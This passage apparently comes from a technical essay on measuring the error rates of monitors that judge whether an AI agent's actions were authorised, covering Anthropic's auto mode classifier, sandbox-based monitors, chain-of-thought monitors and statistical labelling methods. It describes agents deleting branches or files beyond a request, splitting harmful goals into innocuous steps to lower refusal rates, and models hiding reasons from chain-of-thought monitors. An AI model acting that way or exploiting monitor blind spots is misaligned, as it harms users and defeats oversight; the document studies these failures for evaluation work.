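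143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the idea that people stop reading. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

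| | Classifier blocked | Classifier let through |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If a tester used approvals as reference labels, the 910 approved commands would count as authorised. The classifier blocked 800 of them, so its false positive rate on this set would be 88%. It missed 6 of the other 143 commands, so its false negative rate would be 4%. But every command was dangerous and nobody had asked for any of them, so the classifier actually made no false positives here and missed 116 of 1,053 commands, or 11%.

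A click on "approve" is a bad label for a test of intent inference, because the monitor is supposed to protect users from commands they would refuse if they read them. It is still reasonable to treat the click as permission, whatever the user was thinking about, when deciding who is responsible afterwards.

The experiment is limited as a comparison between people and the classifier. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a mistake would have had few consequences for them, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. Each tester saw only one swapped prompt, so the results can't show whether a few people are reliably careful or everyone is occasionally lucky.

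Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same sessions. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. The 0.4% false positive rate that Anthropic reports elsewhere comes from different data, so it may not apply to the sessions behind the 89%.

Finally, the commands were clearly dangerous and unrelated to anything the testers had requested. Recognising them takes attention and some knowledge of what commands do, but little inference about the user. The 89% is therefore little evidence of how the classifier would handle "clean up old branches", where the danger is obvious enough but it is hard to tell what the user allowed.

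Denials are better labels than approvals, because a user who refuses one prompt after approving dozens has probably read it. But they may have refused because they wanted a different method or had to leave for a meeting, so the tester should ask why. The tester could also occasionally ask users, just after they approve a command, what it will do, and use the approval as a label only if they can answer correctly.

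## Can test cases be built so that the intent is known in advance?

A test designer can know the user's intent in advance by inventing the user. The designer first decides what the user wants and permits, then writes a request that such a user might type and an action that an agent might take. The reference label follows from those decisions. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers relied on the same idea, since Anthropic knew that nobody had asked for the dangerous commands it inserted.

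For the branch request, a designer might write two cases with the same action and opposite intents.

| What the user types | What the agent proposes | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete the branch old-login from my laptop. Leave the server alone." | Delete old-login on the server | Unauthorised |
| "Delete the branch old-login on the server. No need to ask me." | Delete old-login on the server | Authorised |

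A monitor that ignores the user's words will give the same verdict on both cases and get one wrong. The pair tests whether the monitor takes the request into account or merely recognises a dangerous command. Almost anyone would agree with both labels, but only because the requests are so plain that the monitor has very little to infer.

### Safe twins

Wu and colleagues, who gave the `make clean` example, built pairs like these on a larger scale, but they kept the request fixed and varied what the command does. They built them to test Caper, a monitor that runs each command in a sandbox, checks its effects, and undoes them if it blocks the command.

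The test cases started from 13 small projects, each with an ordinary request such as "Deploy the project to the staging directory by running ./tool". In the dangerous version, the tool does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention, such as the source code. The safe twin has the same files, request and command, but its tool only does the job. The tools were readable scripts, chains of scripts, or compiled programs that the agent couldn't read. This gave 102 dangerous tasks and 102 safe twins.

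Blocking a twin is a false positive by construction, because the user named the command and the command damages nothing. Wu and colleagues ran every tool to confirm that it worked as planned. They also showed two language models the full code and the resulting file changes, and the models' verdicts matched the labels for all 1,224 calls.

| Monitor | Blocked the harmful command | Blocked the same command in the safe twin |
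|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| TS-Guard | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Caper | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The first three monitors judge from text and don't observe what the command does. When a monitor receives the same input for both twins, any difference in its verdicts is random. Its false negative and false positive rates therefore add up to 100%, and making it stricter lowers the false negative rate only by raising the false positive rate. When Wu and colleagues withheld the report of effects from Caper's own approver, it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. On a test set with no twins, that approver would have appeared accurate just because it blocked so often.

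The auto mode figures don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it, because Wu and colleagues ran its classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, with a third company's model as the agent. The comparison also tests little of the classifier's ability to infer intent, because nobody who asks for a deployment wants their source code destroyed, and the hard part is finding out what the tool does.

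Wu and colleagues required that the harm never touch a file that the request names or produces, so that the intent would be easy to read. This rule removed 39 candidate tasks in which the request asked for a move and the tool copied the files and then deleted the originals. Someone would have had to interpret those requests to decide whether the deletion went too far.

Even labeling a twin safe involves a policy choice. When Caper's approver had to predict effects instead of observing them, it blocked every twin whose tool was a compiled program. All of those blocks count as errors under the labels, which depend on an outcome the monitor had no way to check. But a cautious user might want a monitor to stop a program that nobody can read.

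### When the designer doesn't control the action

In the branch pair, the designer wrote both the request and the agent's action. In many other tests, a real agent acts freely, and someone then has to decide whether what it did was the planted harm.

In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) planted hazards in 716 coding tasks. Some tasks hide malicious instructions in project files, some offer the agent a risky shortcut, and some contain a warning that the agent will find only if it looks around. A labeling procedure, called an oracle, marks a finished run as harmful if its commands match a forbidden pattern, their apparent effects break a safety rule, or a language model judges that harm occurred.

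Wu and colleagues used 682 of these tasks and found that the oracle raised false alarms. In one task, the harmful act was `git branch -D`, which deletes a branch even if that loses unmerged work. The oracle ignored case, so it also flagged `git branch -d`, which normally refuses to delete a branch with unmerged work. In another task, it counted a local database reset as harm although the user had asked for it. It also flagged a database column called `would_delete` as a deletion.

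Wu and colleagues corrected the oracle and rescored every system. The share of harmful runs fell from 16.0% to 14.8% with auto mode, and from 9.0% to 6.7% with Caper. Caper had the lowest rate both before and after, but the corrections reduced its rate by about a quarter and auto mode's by less than a tenth. The corrections would be more reassuring if people without a system in the comparison had made them. The main changes Wu and colleagues list all remove false alarms, so the oracle may still miss some harms.

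*SABER* also shows that a designer has to choose which sense of intent to plant. In 233 of the 682 tasks, the user explicitly requests something that the state of the project shows to be dangerous. Hu and colleagues give the example of a database reset, which is routine in development but can be catastrophic in production. *SABER* labels carrying out the request as a failure. That's a sensible standard for an agent, but the user did ask for the reset, and may not have known which database it would affect. Like Carla, they authorised an action that they wouldn't endorse afterwards. A monitor that correctly judged authorisation would be marked wrong here.

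### Harmful goals split into harmless-looking steps

A test designer can also choose a malicious goal and then write requests that serve it. To prepare a phishing attack, for example, a user might ask an agent for a list of a company's staff, then for a polite email from its IT department, then for a page that resembles its login screen. No single request reveals the goal, but the designer knows it because they chose it.

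In *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, an ICLR 2025 workshop paper, researchers wrote 50 agent tasks in eight categories, including fraud, disinformation and harassment. Splitting harmful tasks into steps cut GPT-4o's refusal rate from 50% to 10%. Other models then acted as monitors, inferring from the steps whether the user was malicious, with at most 86% accuracy. The monitors did worse on split tasks than on harmful goals stated outright, and much worse when the researchers mixed in unrelated harmless steps. Combining monitors didn't reliably help.

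Accuracy doesn't reveal the two error rates, because it also depends on what share of the sequences are malicious. If 80% were malicious, a monitor that flagged everything would be 80% accurate.

A wrong verdict may not indicate a flaw in the monitor either. A security trainer preparing a staff exercise could send the same three phishing requests. If the test designer had chosen that innocent intent, the monitor would receive the same input but the correct label would be different. The designer knows the label in both cases, but the transcript doesn't contain the evidence for it. Some of the gap between 86% and 100% could come from cases like this, which a monitor could get right only by luck.

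The designer may also have to decide *when* an intent becomes harmful. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), a monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between the first harmful commitment and the agent carrying out the overall goal. A monitor that first raised a flag at the staff list might be right about the user and still get no credit, if the designer placed the first harmful commitment later.

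### Success in a simulated environment

Simulated environments can supply labels too, because the environment specifies what counts as completing the task. *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) tests a monitor called InferAct on online shopping, household chores and question answering. A shopping task might be to buy a white vanity bench for under $50. A program can then check whether an alarm at the "Buy Now" button is justified by comparing the colour and price of the selected item with the request.

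InferAct infers a task from the agent's actions, then compares it with the user's request. Running on Llama 3 70B, one version had a macro-F1 score of 0.83 on the chores and 0.62 on the shopping tasks. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising faulty runs and sound ones. These models are long out of date, but the method of checking alarms against the simulated task still applies. When an agent had to heat an apple and put it in the fridge, GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a monitor, raised an alarm because the apple might need slicing first. A real user might have wanted that, but the simulated task didn't include slicing, so the alarm was wrong.

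Fang and colleagues state in a footnote that the user's task is always "clear and unambiguous" and leave ambiguous instructions to other research. Their check also measures whether the agent completed the task, not whether the user permitted everything it did. An agent that bought the right bench but also signed the user up for a store card without permission would still pass.

InferAct accepts an action that is more specific than the request, as long as it fulfils the request. If the user wants a vanity bench, a grey one with metal legs will do. In the branch case, deleting every old branch on the laptop and the server fulfils "clean up old branches", so this rule would allow the deletion, whereas Anthropic's would block it.

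### Changing one input and watching the behaviour

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues introduced a way to get labels from an experiment for monitors that look for outside influences in a model's chain of thought. According to *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), testers run the same questions with and without an influence to establish its effect, and the monitor doesn't see the final answer. For instance, testers might add what looks like a leaked answer to the prompt. If the model gives that answer far more often with the leak than without it, the leak is affecting its behaviour, whatever appears in its written reasoning.

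*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* applies this to small nudges. For example, a user choosing a flight mentions in passing that one airline has been criticised for its labour practices, and the model switches its recommendation. Across similar everyday choices, the monitor detected the nudge in only 16% of switches. It detected 62% when the user told the model to act on the nudge and hide the reason, because the instruction often appeared in the model's reasoning. So a test that uses explicit instructions can greatly overstate how well a monitor detects casual nudges. The gap varied by task, and on open-ended coding the monitor caught 93% of the casual nudges.

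In the check against 120 human-labelled cases, most disagreements were over reasoning that discussed the nudge and then dismissed it. The monitor tended to count this as influence, but the person did not. The experiment could show that the behaviour had shifted, but a reader still had to judge whether the text revealed the reason.

Experiments like these also can't show which individual answers the influence caused. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate how much this matters. Suppose a model gives the leaked answer in 80 of 100 runs with the leak and in 20 of 100 without it. About 20 of the 80 would probably have occurred anyway, so the leak caused about 60, but nobody knows which 60. The monitor flags 48 of the 80. If all 48 flags fell on answers the leak caused, the monitor caught 48 of 60, or 80%. If 20 of the flags fell on answers that would have occurred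 anyway, it caught only 28, or 47%.

In general, let *p*₁ and *p*₀ be the shares of runs that give the leaked answer with and without the leak, and let *d* be the share of the leaked answers in the first group that the monitor flags. With *R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁, the monitor's detection rate on answers that the leak caused satisfies

(*d* + *R* − 1)/*R* ≤ detection rate ≤ *d*/*R*

with the ends cut off at 0 and 1. The usual score takes the upper end, 80% in the example. More runs won't close the gap unless the model never gives the leaked answer without the leak. The choice of bound can change a conclusion. In one comparison by Fu and colleagues, training a model to explain itself raised its score by 12.5 points when they used the upper bound and lowered it by 6.2 points when they used the lower.

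When a hint has only a weak influence, the range of possible catch rates is too wide to be useful. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) keeps cases in which a hint changes at least 5% of the model's outputs. If a hint raised the share of answers matching it from 20% to 25%, a monitor that flagged 30% of those answers might have caught all the ones the hint caused, or none.

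Testers can avoid weak influences by keeping only questions where the effect is clear, but this can introduce a different error. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that scoring a monitor on the same responses used to pick the questions overstates how much behaviour it should have detected. Suppose a leak raises the share of responses that give the leaked answer from 40% to 60%. With 18 responses in each condition, a typical result such as 11 against 7 fails the company's test for a reliable effect, while a lucky 12 against 6 passes. Questions like this one therefore enter the test only when chance has exaggerated the effect. In the lucky sample, the leak seems to have caused half of the leaked answers, though it really caused a third. A monitor that flags 30% of them would score 60% (30% divided by a half), but the true rates would give it 90% (30% divided by a third).

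Reflection AI reduces this bias by generating 30 responses in each condition, using 18 to choose the questions and the other 12 to score the monitor. Splitting the responses this way makes monitors look better, and using the lower bound instead of the upper makes them look worse, so readers need to know about both choices before comparing published scores.

The method used in these experiments carries over to intent monitors, although none of the experiments measures what a user permitted. A tester can take a real request, add "but don't push anything", and check that the monitor now blocks a push it had allowed. The tester can also add "I'm on the train", which should change nothing. Neither check requires knowing what the original request permitted. Extra text can affect a model just by being there, so the tester also needs a neutral addition of similar length for comparison. One of the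 coding experiments in the implicit-influence study did this by replacing damaging facts about a company with dull ones, such as where it has its headquarters.

### The ambiguous branch request

Adding a clause to the request makes it clearer, but the hard cases are those where the user leaves the clause out. Suppose one designer decides that the user wants only local branches deleted, but writes the request as "clean up old branches". If the agent proposes to delete branches on the server, the label is "unauthorised". A second designer uses the same request but decides that the user means it as permission to tidy the server too, so the label is "authorised". The monitor receives the same input in both cases, so it must get one of them wrong. The same problem arises when a monitor can't see inside a tool and two cases differ only in what the tool does internally.

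The score then depends on how many cases of each kind the designer writes. If 70 of 100 users mean only the laptop and 30 mean the server as well, a monitor that always blocks makes 30 mistakes and one that always allows makes 70. If the proportions are reversed, the ranking reverses too, although neither monitor has changed. The designer therefore still has to guess what people usually mean by "clean up", which planting the intent was supposed to avoid. Anyone who deliberately tests with ambiguous requests, as in AmPermBench, a stress test of auto mode, has to decide what proportions to use.

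A written rule such as Anthropic's would remove the contradiction by making both deletions unauthorised, but then the planted intent would no longer affect the label.

Designers can check whether a planted intent is recoverable by showing the request to people who haven't been told the intent and asking what the request permits. The label is fair if nearly everyone recovers the intent. If they don't, it's hard to fault the monitor for missing it too. Dropping the cases that people get wrong leaves a cleaner test, and many designers do something similar. Hu and colleagues, for example, kept only tasks where the project files alone determine the safe course of action.

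The cases that remain are probably easier than real ones. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), all four monitors caught openly malicious prompts more often than malicious tasks carried out on a computer. That comparison concerns malice rather than permission, and the two sets differ in more than clarity, but it is consistent with the results on split tasks. The false negative rate on plainly worded planted cases is therefore probably lower than the rate in real use.

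A designer can make the wording more natural by letting other people write it. The designer could privately ask 100 developers to suppose they want only their local branches deleted, ask another 100 to suppose they want the server cleaned up too, and have each of them type a request. The designer still assigns the intents, but any vagueness in the wording comes from the developers. Their requests may be less vague than real ones, because the instructions have made everyone think about the server.

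Even then, the designer needs to know how common each goal is in practice. Suppose 60 developers in the first group and 20 in the second type something like "clean up old branches". If the two goals are equally common, 75% of the people who type those words mean only their laptops. If wanting the server tidied is three times as common, the figure is 50%. The experiment can't measure how common each goal is, so the designer has to ask real users. Their answers would give the right mix of test cases, but the monitor still couldn't determine from them which goal a particular user had.

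## Can statistics recover a monitor's error rates without trusted labels?

Users can supply the best labels, but collecting them is slow. Medical statisticians have long faced a similar shortage, because many diseases have no test that is always right. They often estimate how often each test is wrong by comparing several imperfect tests, without finding out who was ill. If that worked for intent, a tester could measure a monitor's error rates using only labels that are easy to collect.

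### Several labellers and no answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when the patient's true response is unknown. Dawid and Skene's observers were five anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery, according to Walter and Irwig (1988) in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. Statisticians call this approach latent class estimation because each case's true class is hidden. For an intent monitor, the hidden class is whether the user authorised the action, and the monitor is just one of the labellers.

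The calculation starts from a guess and improves it:

1. Guess each action's label, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each labeller errs.
3. Use those error rates to work out how likely it is that each action was unauthorised.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the new probabilities as the guesses, until the numbers settle.

In step 3, one good labeller can outvote two worse ones. Suppose half of all actions are unauthorised, and one labeller's accuracy is currently estimated at 90% and two others' at 70% each. If the 90% labeller marks an action as unauthorised and the other two disagree, the action is 62% likely to be unauthorised.

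The method assumes that labellers err independently given the truth. Among actions that users hadn't authorised, one labeller's miss must not make another's more likely, and the same goes for false alarms on authorised actions.

Under that assumption, three labellers are enough. Each has an unknown false positive rate and false negative rate, and the share of unauthorised actions is also unknown, so *R* labellers leave 2*R* + 1 unknowns. Their yes-or-no labels can combine in 2^*R* ways, which gives 2^*R* − 1 independent frequencies for estimating the unknowns. Two labellers give only three frequencies for five unknowns, but three labellers give seven frequencies, which matches the number of unknowns.

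### Three labellers, worked through

The arithmetic is simpler if each labeller is equally accurate on authorised and unauthorised actions. Call the accuracies *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃. Labellers 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so with independent errors their agreement rate is

*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

Let *c*₁₂ be twice this rate minus 1. Then *c*₁₂ = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1), and the other pairs work the same way. Multiplying *c*₁₂ by *c*₁₃ and dividing by *c*₂₃ cancels labellers 2 and 3 and leaves (2*a*₁ − 1)², so

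*a*₁ = (1 + √(*c*₁₂*c*₁₃/*c*₂₃)) / 2

The tester can compute the right-hand side without knowing a single correct label.

Suppose labeller 1 is the monitor, with a true accuracy of 90%, labeller 2 is an AI judge with 80%, and labeller 3 is a researcher with 70%. If their errors are independent, the monitor and judge agree on 74% of actions, the monitor and researcher on 66%, and the judge and researcher on 62%. These rates give *c* values of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, from which the formula correctly returns 90% for the monitor.

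Now suppose the monitor and the judge misread many of the same requests. Their accuracies stay the same, but both are wrong on 8% of actions instead of 2%, so they agree on 86%. The researcher agrees with each of them as often as before.

| | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if monitor and judge share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| AI judge | 80% | 80% | 87% |
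| Researcher | 70% | 70% | 66% |

The monitor is wrong on 10% of actions, but the formula now gives 1%. It also overestimates the error rate of the researcher, the only labeller whose errors are independent. The formula treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, which is valid only if the labellers have no other reason to agree. The circularity gives them another reason, because a monitor and a labeller who infer intent from the same transcript will tend to find the same requests hard. AI models also share many errors even on questions with known answers.

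The tester also has to assume that the labellers do better than chance to justify taking the positive square root in the formula. The negative root gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, which fit the independent agreement rates equally well.

A fourth labeller would help reveal a pair whose errors are correlated. Walter and Irwig point out that four labellers give more frequencies than unknowns, so the tester can check how well the model fits. In the simplified case, for example, independence requires *c*₁₂*c*₃₄ to equal *c*₁₃*c*₂₄.

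But no such check can reveal a misreading that everyone shares. Suppose the usual reading of a request is wrong about what the user permitted on 10% of actions. The monitor matches the usual reading 90% of the time, and the other two labellers match it 80% and 70% of the time, with independent errors. The formula will return exactly those figures. If the labellers' departures from the usual reading are unrelated to whether it is wrong, the monitor's accuracy about what users permitted is only 82%. Adding labellers who follow the same reading would give a more precise estimate of how often the monitor matches that reading, but would not show how often it is right about what users permitted.

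### Real examples from medicine

Walter and Irwig apply the method to three experienced readers who judged chest X-rays of 1,692 men employed in asbestos mines and mills. The estimated false negative rates for readers 1, 2 and 3 were 24%, 36% and 25%. This suggests that reader 2 was less accurate or used different criteria. But Walter and Irwig note that the results are also consistent with correlated errors by readers 1 and 3. With only three readers, the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

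Two tests given to one group of patients don't produce enough data to estimate both the tests' error rates and the prevalence of the disease. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solve this by using two groups, one with a higher prevalence than the other. If each test has the same error rates in both groups, there are six unknowns (four error rates and two prevalences) and six independent frequencies from which to estimate them.

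They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, with data on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The estimated false negative rates were 3.4% for the Mantoux and 3.1% for the Tine. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by growing the bacteria in a laboratory, the rates were 3.0% and 3.3%, well within the margins of error. The method succeeded here, although the check is not fully independent, because the confirmed patients come from the same published study as the sanatorium data.

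Both conditions are harder to meet for intent. Hui and Walter think independent errors are a reasonable assumption when two tests have "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two readings of one transcript have the same basis. A user's own answer and a reading of the transcript are closer to having unrelated bases, but a tester who has users' answers could just use them as labels.

Error rates may not be the same across groups either. A tester could compare ordinary sessions with sessions from an agent known to overreach. But if that agent mostly oversteps blatantly, the monitor will catch a larger share of unauthorised actions in those sessions than in ordinary ones.

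A less ambitious goal is to rank systems without measuring their error rates. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible without trusted labels when a judge marks each answer as right or wrong, provided the judge is better than chance and makes mistakes at the same rates for every system. The systems' actual scores generally remain unknown. If the judge uses three or more grades, even the ranking can be impossible to recover, however much data there is.

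When a judge shares more misses with one monitor than with another, the equal-rates condition fails. That is why a flawless monitor ranked below a flawed one in the earlier example.

### Correcting cheap labels with a few trusted ones

A tester with some trusted labels can measure the judge's mistakes instead of assuming they are independent. The simplest correction, which Walter and Irwig credit to Rogan and Gladen (1978), uses an imperfect test's known error rates to estimate how common something is.

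Suppose a monitor has let 10,000 actions through, and an AI judge labels 590 of them (5.9%) as unauthorised. Trusted labels have shown that the judge catches 80% of unauthorised actions and wrongly flags 5% of authorised ones. If π is the true share of unauthorised actions among the 10,000, then

0.059 = 0.80π + 0.05(1 − π)

which gives π = 0.009/0.75, or 1.2%. So the monitor missed about 120 unauthorised actions, and 494 of the judge's 590 flags were false alarms. If the monitor also correctly blocked 480 unauthorised actions, its false negative rate is 120 in 600, or 20%.

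In general, if the judge flags a share *t* of all the actions, a share *s* of the unauthorised ones and a share *f* of the authorised ones, then

π = (*t* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

When unauthorised actions are rare, the result depends heavily on *f*. If the judge wrongly flagged 4% of authorised actions instead of 5%, the estimate would be 250 misses. At 6%, it would be slightly below zero. Walter and Irwig mention that the correction can return negative values.

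Errors that the judge shares with the monitor can also bias the estimate through *s*. The judge may catch 80% of unauthorised actions overall but only 30% of those that the monitor missed, because the same requests mislead both. Lowering *s* from 80% to 30% raises the estimate from 120 misses to 360, and the estimated false negative rate from 20% to 43%. The tester therefore has to measure the judge's catch rate on actions that the monitor let through, but few of these are unauthorised. If the true share is 1.2%, a random sample of 500 will contain about six unauthorised actions, which is far too few to measure a catch rate.

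*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate, and includes a version for judges whose accuracy varies by type of case. For a monitor, blocked and permitted actions would be an obvious way to divide the cases.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average directly, without estimating *s* and *f* separately. The tester collects trusted labels for a random sample of *n* cases and has the judge label those and *N* others. The estimate is

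(the judge's average on the *N* cases) + (the trusted average − the judge's average on the *n* cases)

Suppose the tester picks 1,000 of the 10,000 permitted actions at random and asks the users about them. Users say they hadn't permitted 14 (1.4%). The judge flags 61 of the same 1,000 (6.1%) and 5.9% of the other 9,000. The estimate is 5.9 + (1.4 − 6.1) = 1.2%.

This method works even if the judge's errors aren't independent of the monitor's, because the comparison with users will reveal the judge's mistakes on requests that both misclassify. It does need a random sample and correct trusted labels. If researchers infer those labels from the transcript, the test is circular again.

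In this example, the correction is right on average but very noisy. If the true rates are those in the previous example, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 for the users' 1.4% alone, ignoring the judge. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) describes a known remedy, a weighted average of the two estimates. With the best weight, the result is never less precise than the trusted labels alone. Here the corrected estimate would get a weight of only about 14%.

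### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how far any correction of this kind can reduce the need for trusted labels. They consider a model whose outputs (here, the monitor's verdicts) are each right or wrong, and a judge that tries to tell which. If the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the monitor's, no unbiased method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited labels from the judge.

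The theorem applies when the tester draws cases uniformly at random and marks each verdict only as right or wrong. It also treats the judge as a black box, so the method can't use a theory of which requests the judge tends to get wrong.

The proof first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be, to show that no method can beat the weighted version of prediction-powered inference. With unlimited marks from the judge, that version needs 1 − ρ² times as many trusted labels as it would without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true marks. Dorner and colleagues then search through all the error rates that the theorem allows and find that ρ² never exceeds one half.

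To illustrate the limit, suppose the monitor and the judge are each wrong on 500 of 10,000 actions, and never on the same one. They then disagree on 1,000 actions, which include all 500 of the monitor's mistakes and all 500 of the judge's. If they share errors, fewer of the monitor's mistakes show up as disagreements. The formula gives the number of trusted labels needed with a judge to match the precision of 1,000 trusted labels without one.

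| Actions that both get wrong | Trusted labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 530 |
| 25 (independent errors) | about 550 |
| 250 | about 780 |
| 400 | about 910 |
| 500 | 1,000 |

Shared errors don't bias prediction-powered inference the way they bias latent class estimation, but they make the judge's labels less useful. Although the judge is 95% accurate in every row, it always agrees with the monitor in the bottom row and so adds no information there. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge makes all of the monitor's errors and some others, it can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by at most one-ninth.

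The savings can be small even when a judge seems good. In the example of the 10,000 permitted actions, the monitor was right to allow 98.8% of them, and the judge labelled 94.8% correctly. The theorem therefore applies, and the actual saving is only about 12%. A judge would escape the limit only if it was wrong on fewer than 1.2% of these actions, which is hard when the monitor has already let them through.

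### What happened on real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues calculated how far AI judges could reduce the number of trusted labels needed on three benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges. The largest possible reduction was less than half except when strong judges marked Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench and TruthfulQA, it was always less than half. These models are old, but the theorem depends only on how accurate the judge is compared with the system it marks.

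Another of their experiments shows that a more accurate judge can be worse at ranking models. They took Claude Sonnet's answers on MMLU and corrected some of the wrong ones, creating fictitious models that were strictly better than Claude. GPT-4, which was 84% accurate as a judge, ranked them in reverse order. A simulated judge that was only 60% accurate, but made its mistakes at random, preserved the correct order almost perfectly.

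A more accurate judge can further reduce the number of trusted labels needed. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as the monitor, the maximum reduction rises from a factor of 2 to 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could at best cut the labels needed to a quarter. A judge that can read the rest of the session or run the code might be that accurate. On MMLU, it also helped somewhat to score each answer by the probability the judge model gave it when answering the question itself, instead of marking it right or wrong. When the questions were divided by subject, the number of labels needed rarely fell by more than half.

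### When a request has no single right label

All these methods assume that every action has one correct label, even if nobody knows it. An action may have no such label if the user never thought about the point at issue. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* notes that a task can also lack a single correct response when the instruction gives too little context to infer the speaker's intent.

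Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study how this affects tests of AI judges in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Testers usually make human raters choose one label, which the researchers call forced choice. Raters can instead give a response set, which includes every label they consider reasonable.

Forced choice, where each labeller must pick one answer, can make two different cases look identical. Suppose 60% of labellers mark each of two deletions as unauthorised and the rest mark it as authorised. For one deletion, every labeller is sure. For the other, every labeller thinks both answers are reasonable, and 60% pick "unauthorised" to be safe. Response sets, where labellers mark every answer they find reasonable, would separate the two cases. An early version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* proves that forced choices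 alone cannot, even if labellers never make mistakes.

People and models may break ties differently when they are unsure. If researchers usually pick "unauthorised" in such cases and a monitor allows the action, the test will count false negatives that reflect only this difference. If both break ties the same way, they will appear to agree on what the user permitted. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that a judge chosen by forced-choice labels could perform up to 31% worse than one chosen by response sets.

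The early version suggests adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. In its simulations, one rating per case with that option was as useful for choosing a judge as three without it. This is probably good advice for intent labels, but it creates a third grade. Vossler and colleagues show that a tester with three grades and no trusted labels may not even be able to rank the systems.

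### Scoring a monitor against a distribution

If labels legitimately vary, a tester can keep the whole distribution of labels instead of taking the majority. Suppose 100 users type "clean up old branches", and 70 of them say they hadn't permitted deletions on the server. Monitor A gives a 95% probability that such a deletion is unauthorised, and monitor B gives 65%. Both block the deletion, so both are correct by majority vote, but B's estimate is much closer to the 70% of users who said they hadn't permitted it.

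One way to score them is the squared difference from the users' share, 0.70. This gives 0.0625 for A and 0.0025 for B. Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If *p* is the share of users who hadn't permitted the action and *m* is the monitor's probability, it is

*p* ln(*p*/*m*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*))

The penalty is zero when the two match. Here it is 0.32 for A and 0.006 for B. A completely certain monitor would get an infinite penalty, because 30 users had permitted the deletion. If a monitor gives only yes-or-no verdicts, running it many times on the same request gives an estimate of *m*, but this measures how much its answers vary, which may differ from how uncertain it should be.

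A good match to the distribution doesn't guarantee good decisions. In a case study of toxic comments in the early version, selecting by one direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence led to a judge that made the same allow-or-suppress decision as the human ratings only 6% of the time. Another judge agreed with them 61% of the time. For a monitor that blocks actions, the tester should also compare decisions. The company sets a threshold, such as blocking any action that at least 20% of users in that position hadn't permitted, and the tester counts how often the monitor's verdict matches the decision this threshold gives. The early version calls the choice of threshold a policy decision. For an irreversible deletion, a low threshold seems reasonable.

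The tester could also count a verdict as acceptable if enough labellers included it in their response sets. This avoids penalising a monitor for choosing between two reasonable readings. But it would be too lenient in Ben's case, because he hadn't permitted the deletion that made his colleague lose work, even if a stranger might have found it reasonable.

The distribution also has to come from the right people. If 70% of researchers think a deletion was unauthorised, it doesn't follow that 70% of users hadn't permitted it, because each researcher may be guessing the most common intent.

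## What do the published error rates of deployed intent monitors rest on?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures for the monitors they ship. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report what they call the first independent test of Anthropic's auto mode, on a set of cases named AmPermBench. The labels behind the main figures come from very different sources.

| Published figure | Cases | Who or what supplied the labels |
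|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026: 0.4% false positives | 10,000 tool calls from employees' sessions | Not stated |
| Anthropic, March 2026: 17% false negatives | 52 overeager actions from employees' sessions | An employee's denial, or a later flag |
| Anthropic, March 2026: 5.7% false negatives | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data | The test's design |
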